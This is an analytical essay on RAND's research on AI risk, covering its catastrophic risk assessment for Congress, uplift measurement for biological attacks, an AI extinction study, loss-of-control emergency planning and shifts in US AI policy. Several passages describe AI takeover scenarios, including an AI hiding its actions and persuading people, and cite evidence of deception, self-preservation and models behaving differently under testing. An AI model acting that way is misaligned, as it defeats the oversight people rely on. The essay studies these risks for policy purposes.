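The researchers consider AI as a danger in its own right in a short section on "global human disempowerment". The section gives the usual argument that a system much more intelligent than people might pursue goals that harm them, take power and resources to achieve those goals, and be impossible to stop. They call the chance of this over 100 years unknowable, but write that there is "no compelling evidence" it could happen in the next 30. They describe such scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

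The researchers' support for the 30-year claim is thin. They cite one article about AI consciousness and one paper on whether language models' apparently sudden new abilities are real. A system wouldn't need to be conscious to take control, and it could become dangerous through gradual improvement. The claim is still accurate if it means only that nobody had shown how a takeover would happen. But elsewhere in the assessment the researchers warn that low confidence "is not a proxy for low probability", and officials could easily confuse the two here.

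The expert surveys cited in the assessment don't support treating the danger as negligible. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, at 5 percent. In another study, 80 participants, many with a background in existential risk, gave a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The nuclear chapter includes an expert forecast of 3.4 percent for a nuclear catastrophe by the same year. These are opinions, and people who study existential risk may be unusually worried about it. The same caveats apply to the nuclear forecast, yet the RAND team treats nuclear war as a clear global catastrophic risk.

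RAND has since taken the possibility more seriously. Its AGI exercises included a rogue AI. In September 2026 it published a US strategy for artificial superintelligence, which RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* lists as featured research.

### Comparison with asteroids

In the asteroid chapter, the researchers apply the common method to good measurements and estimate the average interval between impacts for each size of asteroid. If impacts occur independently and at a constant rate, those intervals determine the chance of at least one impact in the Act's 30-year period.

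| Diameter | Area of devastation | Average interval | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | A city | 100 years | 26% |
| 300 metres | A country | 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| 3,000 metres | The world | 10 million years | 0.0003% |

Even these figures overstate the danger from the largest asteroids. Astronomers have found most of those more than a kilometre wide, and none of those found threatens Earth for at least a century. A small asteroid could strike without warning, but it would probably land in the sea or somewhere with few people.

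The researchers can also estimate the damage. An asteroid about 60 metres wide that hit near a medium-sized US city would release as much energy as an 11-megaton nuclear bomb and probably kill tens of thousands of people. Officials could respond as they do to a hurricane if they had a few days' warning, or try to deflect the asteroid if they had many years. NASA tested one deflection method in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid.

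AI has no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and no single measurement, like an asteroid's diameter, that predicts the damage. The AI chapter gives no estimate of deaths, even to the nearest order of magnitude. It also doesn't go through the four kinds of harm in turn, although one of them, "reduced human capability", would describe a future in which people had lost control of their own affairs.

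The method's deeper problem with AI is that it concentrates on each hazard's direct effects, because Willis and colleagues had little confidence in anyone's understanding of the indirect ones. If AI mainly amplifies other dangers, most of its effects are indirect, so the method is least suited to the aspect of AI that the team considered most important. The method also makes double counting hard to avoid, since a war that starts because of a faulty AI warning belongs in both the AI and the nuclear chapters.

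RAND could instead have studied one pathway at a time, for example by estimating how often a warning system produces false alarms, how often officials would believe them, and what those officials would do next. Its exercises and uplift experiments are closer to this approach. They can't be used to estimate the total risk from AI, but they can show which step most needs attention.

### What officials could do with it

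The researchers sort the mitigation options for each hazard into four groups. For AI, the options for preventing a catastrophe include building safer systems, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring systems after release, and being able to withdraw or change them. They also include pausing AI development until safety rules are in place, which the researchers present as a measure many people want, not as their own advice.

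*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* describes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a step towards safer systems, but its AI chapter does not mention that RAND staff had helped to draft the order. President Trump revoked the order less than three months after RAND published the assessment.

The researchers mark the fourth group, response and recovery, "not applicable" for AI because AI could cause a catastrophe in too many undefined ways. This is odd in a study for FEMA, whose job is largely response and recovery. It also conflicts with the idea of AI as an amplifier. If AI helped someone start a pandemic, hospitals would need the same beds and vaccines as in any other pandemic. If it shut down the power grid, people would need food, water and electricity, as in any other outage.

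The team's general advice is to adopt measures that help with many hazards at once, such as stronger public services and civil defence, and to test each plan against a wide range of scenarios. The Senate committee similarly wanted the strategy to allow for several levels of infrastructure failure. Planners could prepare for such failures without first settling how likely AI is to cause one.

Willis and colleagues also recommend more federally funded research, more international cooperation, and plans for hazards that people understand well enough. FEMA could start planning immediately for small asteroids and stronger hurricanes. For hazards such as AI, they recommend adding scenario planning, games and exercises to conventional risk management. This is sensible when nobody can calculate a probability, but it does little to help officials decide how much to spend on AI risk.

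The assessment met only the first of the Act's requirements. When RAND published it, DHS and FEMA still had to turn it into a strategy and test that strategy in an exercise. For asteroids, they could follow the model of the four tabletop exercises that NASA and FEMA had held between 2013 and 2022. An AI exercise would need a more speculative scenario, but it could show whether the agencies know who would be in charge, which systems they could shut down, and how they would communicate if the usual networks failed.

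## What changed when safety concerns became threat actors and uplift

In its assessment for Congress, RAND had trouble fitting AI into a method that also had to cover asteroids. Its researchers had less difficulty with model theft and biological attacks because they first turned each concern into a question about an attacker. The table shows how people worried about AI safety expressed three concerns and how RAND's reports reframed them.

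| | Theft of models | Help with a pandemic | AI that its makers can't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier wording** | "Unintended proliferation of dangerous models" | Students with chatbots quickly found out about pandemic pathogens | "Irreversible loss of human control" |
| **Attacker** | Five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states | Nonstate groups and individuals | The AI system itself |
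| **What needs protecting** | The model's weights | The public | Human oversight and essential services |
| **Baseline** | A technology company with basic security | People with only the internet | None |
| **Recommended measures** | Defences matched to each class of attacker | More sensitive tests of newer models | Agreed warning signs, emergency procedures and ways to contain the system |

The wording on theft comes from Muehlhauser, who didn't specify in his April 2023 list who might steal the models. He justified regulation by citing a survey in which half the experts who responded saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

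In the introduction to their 2024 report on model weights, RAND's researchers argued for better security on the grounds of intellectual property, public safety and national security, and didn't mention extinction. They cited two statements that governments had already approved, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 and a United Nations resolution. An official could accept their case without taking a position on whether AI might kill everyone.

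The developer's role changed too. Muehlhauser also wanted to make developers liable for harm, require them to report certain incidents, and create ways to shut down large computing clusters quickly. Those proposals treat the developer as a possible source of danger. In RAND's study of theft, the developer is mainly a victim. Companies had an obvious reason to prefer this approach, since the defences protect their property as well as the public.

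In a later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish thanked people at RAND and Pattern Labs for working on the problem of theft, which he had raised in 2022.

The earlier wording on pandemics relied on the 2023 classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, writes in its textbook that the students needed only an hour with chatbots to gather sensitive information. Mouton and colleagues asked instead whether attackers planned better with a chatbot than with only the internet. This comparison could produce evidence against the concern, and the early evidence did go against it.

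The new question was also narrower. None of RAND's four scenarios involved a government's own weapons programme or an accident in a legitimate laboratory.

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, warned of the third concern, losing control over autonomous AI. When Mitre presented his five problems to senators in 2025, he described AGI as a possible actor in its own right. This puts AGI in the attacker's place in the table, but there is still no baseline.

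### Why this form suits officials

When a problem involves an attacker, officials can usually tell which agency is responsible for it. Counterintelligence agencies already look for foreign spies, and health and defence departments plan for biological attacks. Adding AI to one of their programmes is easier than persuading a legislature to create an agency for a danger that has never occurred.

In July 2024, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was founded to design US nuclear weapons, started testing how well the AI model GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, such as growing cells. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), which RAND's Greg McKelvey co-authored, described the tests.

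Security also appeals to politicians who dislike regulation. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued in 2025 that Republicans had little interest in regulating a commercial technology but might want a strategic one to be safe and reliable. In the 80,000 Hours podcast compilation *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*, former White House adviser Tantum Collins explains why information security is one of the few AI issues that unite people.

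The British government similarly narrowed its work in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the institute would concentrate on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute later commissioned RAND to run a trial testing whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks.

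### Uplift as a number

Officials also like things they can measure. Uplift can be written as a subtraction:

U = p₁ − p₀

Here p₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with AI, and p₀ is the chance without it. If N people each make one attempt, AI adds N × U to the expected number of successes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds without AI and three in 10,000 succeed with it. The uplift is two more successes per 10,000 attempts, and whether that matters depends on how many people try.

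| Independent attempts | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI | Chance of at least one without AI | Chance of at least one with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 39% | 78% |

An official could reasonably focus on other risks if only ten attempts were expected, but with 5,000 attempts, the same uplift could change a successful attack from unlikely to likely. If each success could start a pandemic, preventing that increase in risk would be worth a great deal of money.

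An ordinary trial would almost certainly miss an uplift this small. Researchers would need nearly 80,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual standard of significance. Active Site's laboratory trial had 77 people using AI. Researchers therefore measure uplift on easier tasks, where more people succeed, and have to judge what the results imply about a real attack.

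The formula also leaves out any effect of AI on the number of people who try. Suppose 1,000 people would attempt an attack without AI, but chatbots encourage another 1,000. Expected successes rise from 0.1 to 0.6, and half of the final figure comes from the extra attempts. A trial can't detect this effect because its participants have already agreed to take part.

### When the system is the danger

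RAND defines its five classes of attacker by their resources. Those resources are a poor measure of the danger from a misaligned AI system, which pursues something other than what its makers intended, because the developer builds the system, pays for its computers and gives it access to the network. Each improvement to the model may also make it more capable of attacking.

Uplift doesn't help here either. Without AI there is no chance of losing control of an AI, so p₀ is zero and the uplift is the whole risk, p₁, which officials still need to estimate.

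Attribution and deterrence are also difficult. Players in the rogue AI exercise that Smith and colleagues ran found that a government has to know who attacked before it can choose a response. A government can threaten China with retaliation, but it is unclear what would deter a rogue AI.

Some defences work whoever the attacker is. Another RAND paper proposed protecting US infrastructure against attacks by a future superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a forum post about that paper, points out that successful protection would also stop a criminal, a rogue state or an AI company that used an obedient system to seize power. The task is still to guard a target, but the defences would have to withstand an attacker much more capable than the people who designed them.

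### Whether AI could cause extinction

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined the most extreme danger from AI. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who proposed and led the study, explained it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then looked for scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change that might prove it wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of civilisation with some survivors as extinction.

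They concluded that nuclear weapons probably couldn't cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people would be too numerous and spread out to all be killed. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Disease was harder to rule out. An illness that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer's team thought a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The illness would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent to leave fewer than 5,000. The team thought a combination of designed pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

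Ordinary climate change would not be enough either, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But industry can produce gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise this without international monitors stopping it.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

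- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going once there were no people to maintain it

Vermeer judged that causing extinction would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident, but that someone might create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He opposed halting AI development because people care about its likely benefits. He recommended reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first three would be useful even to an official who thought the idea of a hostile AI was absurd.

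This is a typical RAND threat assessment. The researchers assumed the AI had a hostile aim and asked what resources it would need. Alignment researchers mostly study the earlier questions of how a system might acquire such an aim and whether anyone could detect it.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes the related objection that an AI already in control could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. The AI would also have no reason to hurry, so a few isolated communities would not save the species.

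The objection is strong against the idea that remote survivors would be a lasting obstacle. But it assumes the AI has already taken control, which is the hardest step in the scenario and overlaps heavily with two of the RAND team's four requirements. The two sides disagree more about how likely an AI is to take control, which the team did not estimate, than about what it could do afterward.

### Planning for a loss of control

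RAND's European researchers dealt with that earlier stage in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published on 30 July 2025. The report defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition doesn't require the AI to be hostile or to want anything.

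They call the danger "increasingly plausible", whereas RAND's assessment for Congress had found no compelling evidence that people could lose control of their future to AI within 30 years. They cite research showing early signs of deception, self-preservation and the ability to self-replicate. Governments have no common way to recognise a loss of control, and companies have no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

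Testing may not give enough warning because models may behave differently in tests than in real use. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough. Containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and warning signs, and that developers practise their emergency procedures. They want governments to track computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider making developers report risks and incidents. They also recommend more research on containment and alignment, and better security for model weights.

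Much of this resembles Muehlhauser's 2023 list, which included incident reporting and alignment research. Both are hard to justify if the only danger is theft. The researchers treated a loss of control as an emergency, as governments treat floods and industrial accidents, which let them once again recommend measures aimed at the developer and its system.

Vermeer has also looked at what a government might do if containment failed. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he considers high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools for fighting the rogue system. He picked these because a government could in principle use them quickly and without waiting for others to agree.

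In 2026 RAND Europe returned to a human attacker in its exercises with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks.

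Criminals started the crisis, but much of the players' difficulty came from their government's dependence on FlowGPT's developer. The government had publicly backed and funded the company, so acting against it meant admitting a failure. The players also had no independent way to check what the company told them about the model. They lost what influence they had when a rival model with publicly available weights and few safeguards appeared.

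RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) takes a different approach in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that damaging AI incidents may become "a persistent feature of the environment". He presents resilience and risk management as ways to compete with other countries, which makes accidents a national security concern even when no enemy causes them.

Another option is to rank the failure rather than the attacker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, has a scale that rises to Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work and there are few ways to contain the harm. The paper borrows the idea of "indications and warning" from intelligence work. Officials could use the scale to decide when to act, but they would still need tests that a deceptive model couldn't fool.

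### The dispute over national security

Political scientists use "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as an urgent threat to survival so that people accept extraordinary measures against it. The journal article *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* explains that this can succeed whether or not the threat is real, as long as it persuades the audience.

The case for doing something like this with AI is partly practical. In early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, advises people who care about extreme risks to look for policies that also serve goals officials already have. Her examples include preparing for crises and improving governments' ability to monitor AI, which she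 expects to appeal to national security officials.

Whittlestone says the second benefit must be genuine and warns against promoting safety policies under false pretences. RAND's work on model theft easily meets this condition, because even a government that has never considered extinction risk has good reason to keep a powerful model from a hostile state.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht argues that people who keep predicting a military takeover of AI policy are helping to bring one about. Once officials classify information about what AI can do, they can dismiss outside experts for not knowing it, and voters can't judge the decisions. Defence contracts and military budgets would then make the change hard to reverse. Leicht also fears that unequal access to AI could lead to conflict, that government control would weaken competition between US companies, and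 that a military race would encourage developers to cut corners.

Leicht was responding to a proposal by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors that great powers threaten sabotage to deter one another from building destabilising AI. This is very different from RAND's advice to encrypt model weights and limit who can access them. But both depend on officials seeing AI as a strategic asset, and researchers who persuade them of that can't control which policy they then choose.

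In a footnote to his list, Muehlhauser wrote that subsidies for US chip-making and AI research would probably do slightly more harm than good, partly because they might bring transformative AI sooner. That concern might get lost when safety is described in terms of threat actors and uplift. A defence official who learns that AI will decide the balance of power could easily ask for more subsidies.

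A 2024 essay, *Against Aschenbrenner*, explains this difference using the work of the political scientist Nathan Sears. Sears distinguished national security from the security of humanity, and argued that governments failed to eliminate existential threats in the twentieth century because they kept putting national security first. On this view, whether it is acceptable to treat AI as a security problem depends on whose security officials have in mind.

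Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute object to the methods as well as the politics. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the terms of safety engineering but changing their definitions. The paper is mainly about military use of AI, and its argument isn't specifically about RAND.

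In ordinary safety engineering, someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, then engineers show that a system stays below that level in a particular use. One common standard requires a safety function to fail no more than once in 1,000 times it is needed. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West say that testing an AI model on general tasks can't show that it is safe for choosing military targets or running a power station.

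They take their account of acceptable risk from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. RAND's biology team tested whether uplift differed from zero, but nobody had decided how much uplift would be too much. In the invented example above, 0.02 percentage points could be trivial or intolerable, and a larger experiment wouldn't settle which.

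Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing about motives. They write that AI safety proponents use existential risk and an arms race to speed up military adoption of AI. That may fit some companies, but it doesn't fit Muehlhauser, who wanted licences for frontier models and a way to shut down training runs. Khlaaf and Myers West also consider existential risks speculative, so they would probably not want the alignment research he hoped to fund. Like alignment researchers, they want officials to examine how the system itself can fail, but the two groups worry about different failures.

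The Center for AI Policy didn't mind if the US government renamed its institute as Britain had, as long as the institute tested for technical faults as well as studying misuse. It compared studying only misuse to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot while ignoring whether the plane was safe.

Events since then have given both sides some support. In 2025 Leicht could still argue that the US government had not gone far towards treating AI as a military technology. By 2026, in *Locked Down*, he described "agonising rounds of negotiation" before the administration accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Officials' attention led to a check on dangerous requests, as supporters of security language would have hoped. But Anthropic had to satisfy the officials in private, the secrecy Leicht had warned about.

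Lawmakers have also taken up loss of control, a risk that doesn't require an outside attacker. The term appears in California's law on frontier AI, the European Union's code of practice, and a bill by Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). This weakens the claim that officials will listen only if there is an enemy, although some may have begun paying attention to AI because of spies and pathogens.

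## RAND's AI work after the 2025 change of US administration

President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That ended the reporting duties for AI developers that RAND staff had helped to draft. RAND's security levels for model weights remained in use because AI companies had adopted them voluntarily. Google DeepMind still recommended protections based on them in April 2026.

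### The new government's priorities

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The White House wanted to withhold federal AI money from states with burdensome AI rules. It also counted the revocation of Biden's order as an achievement, because the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" (reproduced with comments in CNAS, 2025).

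The plan's supporters described AI as a race. According to Bailey's *A Deep Dive Into the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, compared the moment to President Kennedy's declaration of the space race. Trump said the United States was in a fast-paced competition "whether we like it or not".

Senator Ted Cruz, who had attacked RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy in 2024, became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2025. A RAND researcher who asked his committee for new rules on AI developers could expect questions about who had paid for the research.

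### Job cuts

RAND announced layoffs in October 2025, cutting 192 jobs worldwide, including 73 of about 800 in Santa Monica (Casuso, 2025, *RAND Lays Off Local Workers*). *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*, Briefly's summary of a local newspaper story, reports that RAND cut more than 11 percent of its staff, which implies that it had employed about 1,700 people.

RAND's spokesman, Jeremy Rawitch, said the institution was "returning to staffing levels of a few years ago" and that its work for clients continued without interruption. He didn't blame the government, but other research organisations blamed it for their own cuts. RTI, a nonprofit research contractor in North Carolina, expected to lose more than 30 percent of its operating revenue and cut 340 US jobs, citing unexpected changes in federal funding, according to EdNC's *The reality of federal cuts*.

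RAND depends on federal contracts too, so lost government work may have contributed to its layoffs, but Rawitch's statement is equally consistent with RAND correcting for having hired too many people. Such causes can be hard to separate. Wadman (2025), in *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*, reported that the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine might lay off up to 250 employees after the government cut their contracts. But the Academies had run deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023, before Trump returned to office.

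The Santa Monica cuts covered 43 job titles. Those who lost their jobs included seven policy analysts, five policy researchers, five behavioural or social scientists and three engineers. RAND's notice to the state listed their titles but not their projects, so it doesn't show how many worked on AI. The AI centre, CAST, was still recruiting in May 2026, and its reliance on gifts probably protected it somewhat from changes in federal contracts.

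### RAND and the AI Action Plan

In early 2025, the White House asked the public what its Artificial Intelligence Action Plan should include. RAND's technology policy centre, TASP, was one of thousands of respondents. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* found that many organisations had raised the same subjects, including export controls, infrastructure, and safety and security.

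Several recommendations in the final plan resemble ideas that RAND's researchers had worked on.

| Recommendation in the plan | Related work at RAND |
|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier models for national security risks | Matheny and Alstott called for testing before release in 2023 |
| Stop malicious customers from obtaining synthetic DNA | Alstott told senators in 2023 that sellers should check their customers |
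| Build high-security data centres for military and intelligence work | RAND published its five security levels in 2024 |
| Enforce export controls on AI chips | Matheny proposed tracking high-performance chips in 2023 |
| Collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise wanted to judge China's progress |

RAND released the Two Moonshots results three months after the plan, so the last match in the table can't be evidence that a published report influenced it. The other ideas came early enough but are too common to trace to one source. The plan has well over a hundred recommendations, and almost any think tank that worked on security could find some of its own ideas among them. None of the matches is as specific as Matheny's 2023 proposal for an unusual use of a particular law, which the White House then adopted.

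The plan also omits the system RAND's leaders had called for most forcefully in 2023, in which officials could refuse to let a developer train or release a dangerous model. It keeps the testing but gives officials no power to act on a bad result.

People worried about catastrophic risks still welcomed parts of the AI Action Plan. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, praised the section on evaluating models, which acknowledges that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including through cyberattacks. Although the administration disliked AI regulation, it had thus accepted two of RAND's main subjects, model testing and misuse, as matters of national security.

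### Computing power, energy and China

Work on AI chips suited the new priorities well, but RAND had begun it before the election. RAND says that CAST studies computing power to calculate how much frontier AI needs and to find out how governments can use it as "an instrument of AI policy". Chips are convenient to regulate because they are physical objects that officials can count, few companies can make the best ones, and a developer needs thousands of them.

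Lennart Heim, who had helped write the 2022 forum post on protecting AI developers from theft, published the RAND commentary *The Rise of DeepSeek* on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI developer whose cheap and capable models had led many people to ask whether US chip controls were failing. The cybersecurity entrepreneur Dmitri Alperovitch cited the commentary in written testimony to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026.

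Alperovitch argued that AI progress "all comes down to compute". He quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying that the company's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips". Because DeepSeek lacked access to the best technology, it needed twice the computing power of its foreign competitors to get the same results.

Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continues, a developer that needs twice as much computing power as its rivals is about eight months behind in efficiency. That delay could matter a great deal in a close race, though it would not keep dangerous capabilities out of China for long. A shortage of chips adds to the delay, because the developer has less computing power but needs more.

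The founder's remark is good evidence that the controls hurt, since he had little reason to flatter American policy. It doesn't show that their benefits outweigh their drawbacks, which include lost sales for US chip makers and a stronger reason for China to develop its own chips. The testimony is better evidence of RAND's influence, because a witness who didn't work for RAND used its research to support an argument before a committee that deals with export policy.

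Large computing clusters need a lot of electricity. The 2023 order's reporting threshold for clusters was equivalent to between 25,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can draw about 700 watts, so a cluster of that size would need roughly 18 to 70 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. A developer that can buy chips but can't get enough electricity may build its data centre abroad, where the US government has less control over who can reach the model weights. This gives CAST a reason to study AI's power needs even if nobody at RAND is concerned with winning an AI race. Officials who want to win that race can use the same research to argue for more power stations.

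RAND also treated computing infrastructure as a regulatory subject in Europe. In July 2025, the month the White House published its plan, RAND's European arm responded to the European Commission's call for evidence on a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act.

RAND's work on China covers how the country uses AI at home as well as which country is ahead. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a November report by Mei and Jake Rinaldi (Mei, 2026), examines the Communist Party's use of AI in policing and domestic security. Xi Jinping has taken more political control of the security services, but the bureaucracy that runs them remains fragmented. Mei and Rinaldi call AI "a workaround, not a restructuring", because it gives leaders a better view of local agencies without merging them. They think this could create new vulnerabilities.

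RAND started that study itself, and a gift from the philanthropist Michael Tang helped pay for it. Its conclusion conflicts with the assumption that more AI always makes China stronger. Open Philanthropy had listed a China centre among the uses of its October 2023 gift, when Biden was president, so RAND did not take up China as a subject in response to Trump's election.

### How the recommendations changed

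The clearest difference between RAND's earlier and later AI work is in what its researchers wanted the US government to do.

| Subject | 2023–24 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of developers | Matheny recommended licences, and Alstott wanted independent assessors | Mitre told the Defense Department to check its strategy against five AGI problems; RAND later recommended tools to monitor frontier AI |
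| Security | Protect model weights from theft | Protect research ideas as well |
| Loss of control | "No compelling evidence" that it could disempower humanity within 30 years | "Increasingly plausible", so governments need emergency plans |
| China | Track advanced chips and keep foreign spies out | Study how a race could start, and how the two countries could verify an agreement |

The terms RAND used also changed. In 2023 Matheny spoke to Congress about a "regulatory framework", and Alstott compared AI testing to the approval of rocket launches. In 2025 RAND's researchers were writing about the balance of power and the rise and fall of nations. Longterm Wiki's list of RAND's publications includes *Building a US National Strategy for the AI Era*, by Michael Mazarr and Anca Agachi, from November 2025. It also includes *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, from October 2025, so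 RAND was still studying how to oversee developers.

This comparison is rough because it sets testimony by RAND's leaders, who were trying to persuade legislators, beside research reports that other people wrote for a wider audience. A fairer test would take every publication from the same centre and count how many recommended a compulsory rule. One row of the table also runs against the political trend. RAND wrote more about loss of control after 2025 than before, even though it was a favourite subject of the AI safety researchers whom the new administration distrusted.

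### Why the emphasis changed

The simplest explanation is that RAND adapted to a new government. Its researchers write for officials, and officials who want to win an AI race are unlikely to read a proposal for licences. Other organisations made similar choices. In March 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonprofit that works on many of the same problems, submitted its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan*, which offered ways to "build trust in American AI" and "deny advantages to adversaries".

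RAND still proposed compulsory rules, but mainly to readers outside Washington, which also fits this explanation. In July 2025, RAND's European researchers suggested that governments consider requiring developers to report risks and incidents. In 2026, the study of AI and cyberattacks that the British government had commissioned recommended that regulators require reports on uplift.

Donors, not the US government, paid for most of RAND's AI work, and the donors didn't change after the election. Open Philanthropy made another gift in May 2025 and a larger one that September. RAND's AI centres didn't depend on the new administration for money, so if RAND adapted, it did so to keep its audience and perhaps to protect its other federal contracts.

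The dates also weaken the case that RAND adapted its work to the new administration. RAND set up its initiative on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023. Mitre and Predd published their paper on the five problems in February 2025, within weeks of the inauguration, so they had probably done most of the thinking under Biden.

RAND's leaders had used the language of national security from the start. In a presentation to the House intelligence committee on 28 February 2023, Matheny described advances in synthetic biology and AI as two significant threats to national security (RAND, 2023). Eight days later, he testified to a Senate committee, and the title of his testimony included both "national security" and "competitiveness". RAND was already working on chip tracking, foreign spies and biological weapons before Trump's second term, so its choice of subjects needs no political explanation.

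Earlier testimony had included licences, but Mitre's March 2025 testimony proposed better defence planning instead. Continuity in RAND's work doesn't explain this change, though Mitre's career and audience could partly explain it. He had run the Defense Department's 2018 strategy and was speaking to a defence subcommittee.

The third possible cause is that AI models improved. This convincingly explains some of the work in 2026, such as RAND's decision to test an AI agent on the exercises that people with chatbots had failed. It may also explain why loss of control became a more respectable subject. But it can't easily explain why a researcher would ask for less regulation, since more dangerous models would strengthen the case for the 2023 proposals.

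This evidence suggests that RAND kept studying the same subjects but changed some of its recommendations. It recommended monitoring, planning and better security to an administration that had rejected compulsory rules. Internal drafts from late 2024 and early 2025 would show whether researchers removed recommendations for political reasons or had already changed their minds.

### New leaders and less testimony

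According to RAND (2026), Mitre became responsible in January 2026 for setting priorities across all of RAND's US research, not only for the division that studies AI. RAND lists Anu Narayanan, who helped lead the catastrophic risk assessment for Congress, as director of its National Security Research Division.

Victoria Coleman, a former director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who had run the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, joined RAND's board in April (RAND, 2026). The board already included Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Janet Napolitano, who was homeland security secretary under President Obama. These trustees could help RAND reach officials in either party. RAND has always recruited trustees from the defence establishment, so their presence isn't evidence of a political turn.

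RAND's leaders appeared before Congress less often to talk about AI. Matheny and Alstott had done so at least five times between February and September 2023. In April 2026, RAND listed its 20 most recent testimonies and written submissions, dated from June 2024 to January 2026. Only one of these, Mitre's, addressed the US Congress on frontier AI, while four were about veterans and their families.

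The drop in testimony may reflect changes in Congress more than changes at RAND. Committees choose their own witnesses, and 2023 was an exceptional year for AI hearings because ChatGPT was new. By then RAND also had other ways to reach officials, including its crisis exercises and public events such as *The Geopolitics of AGI* (Mitre and Predd, 2026), a February webinar on what policymakers should know about the subject.

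### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that brought the government back into testing frontier models. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a White House ceremony because he feared a similar policy could weaken the country's technological edge, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026).

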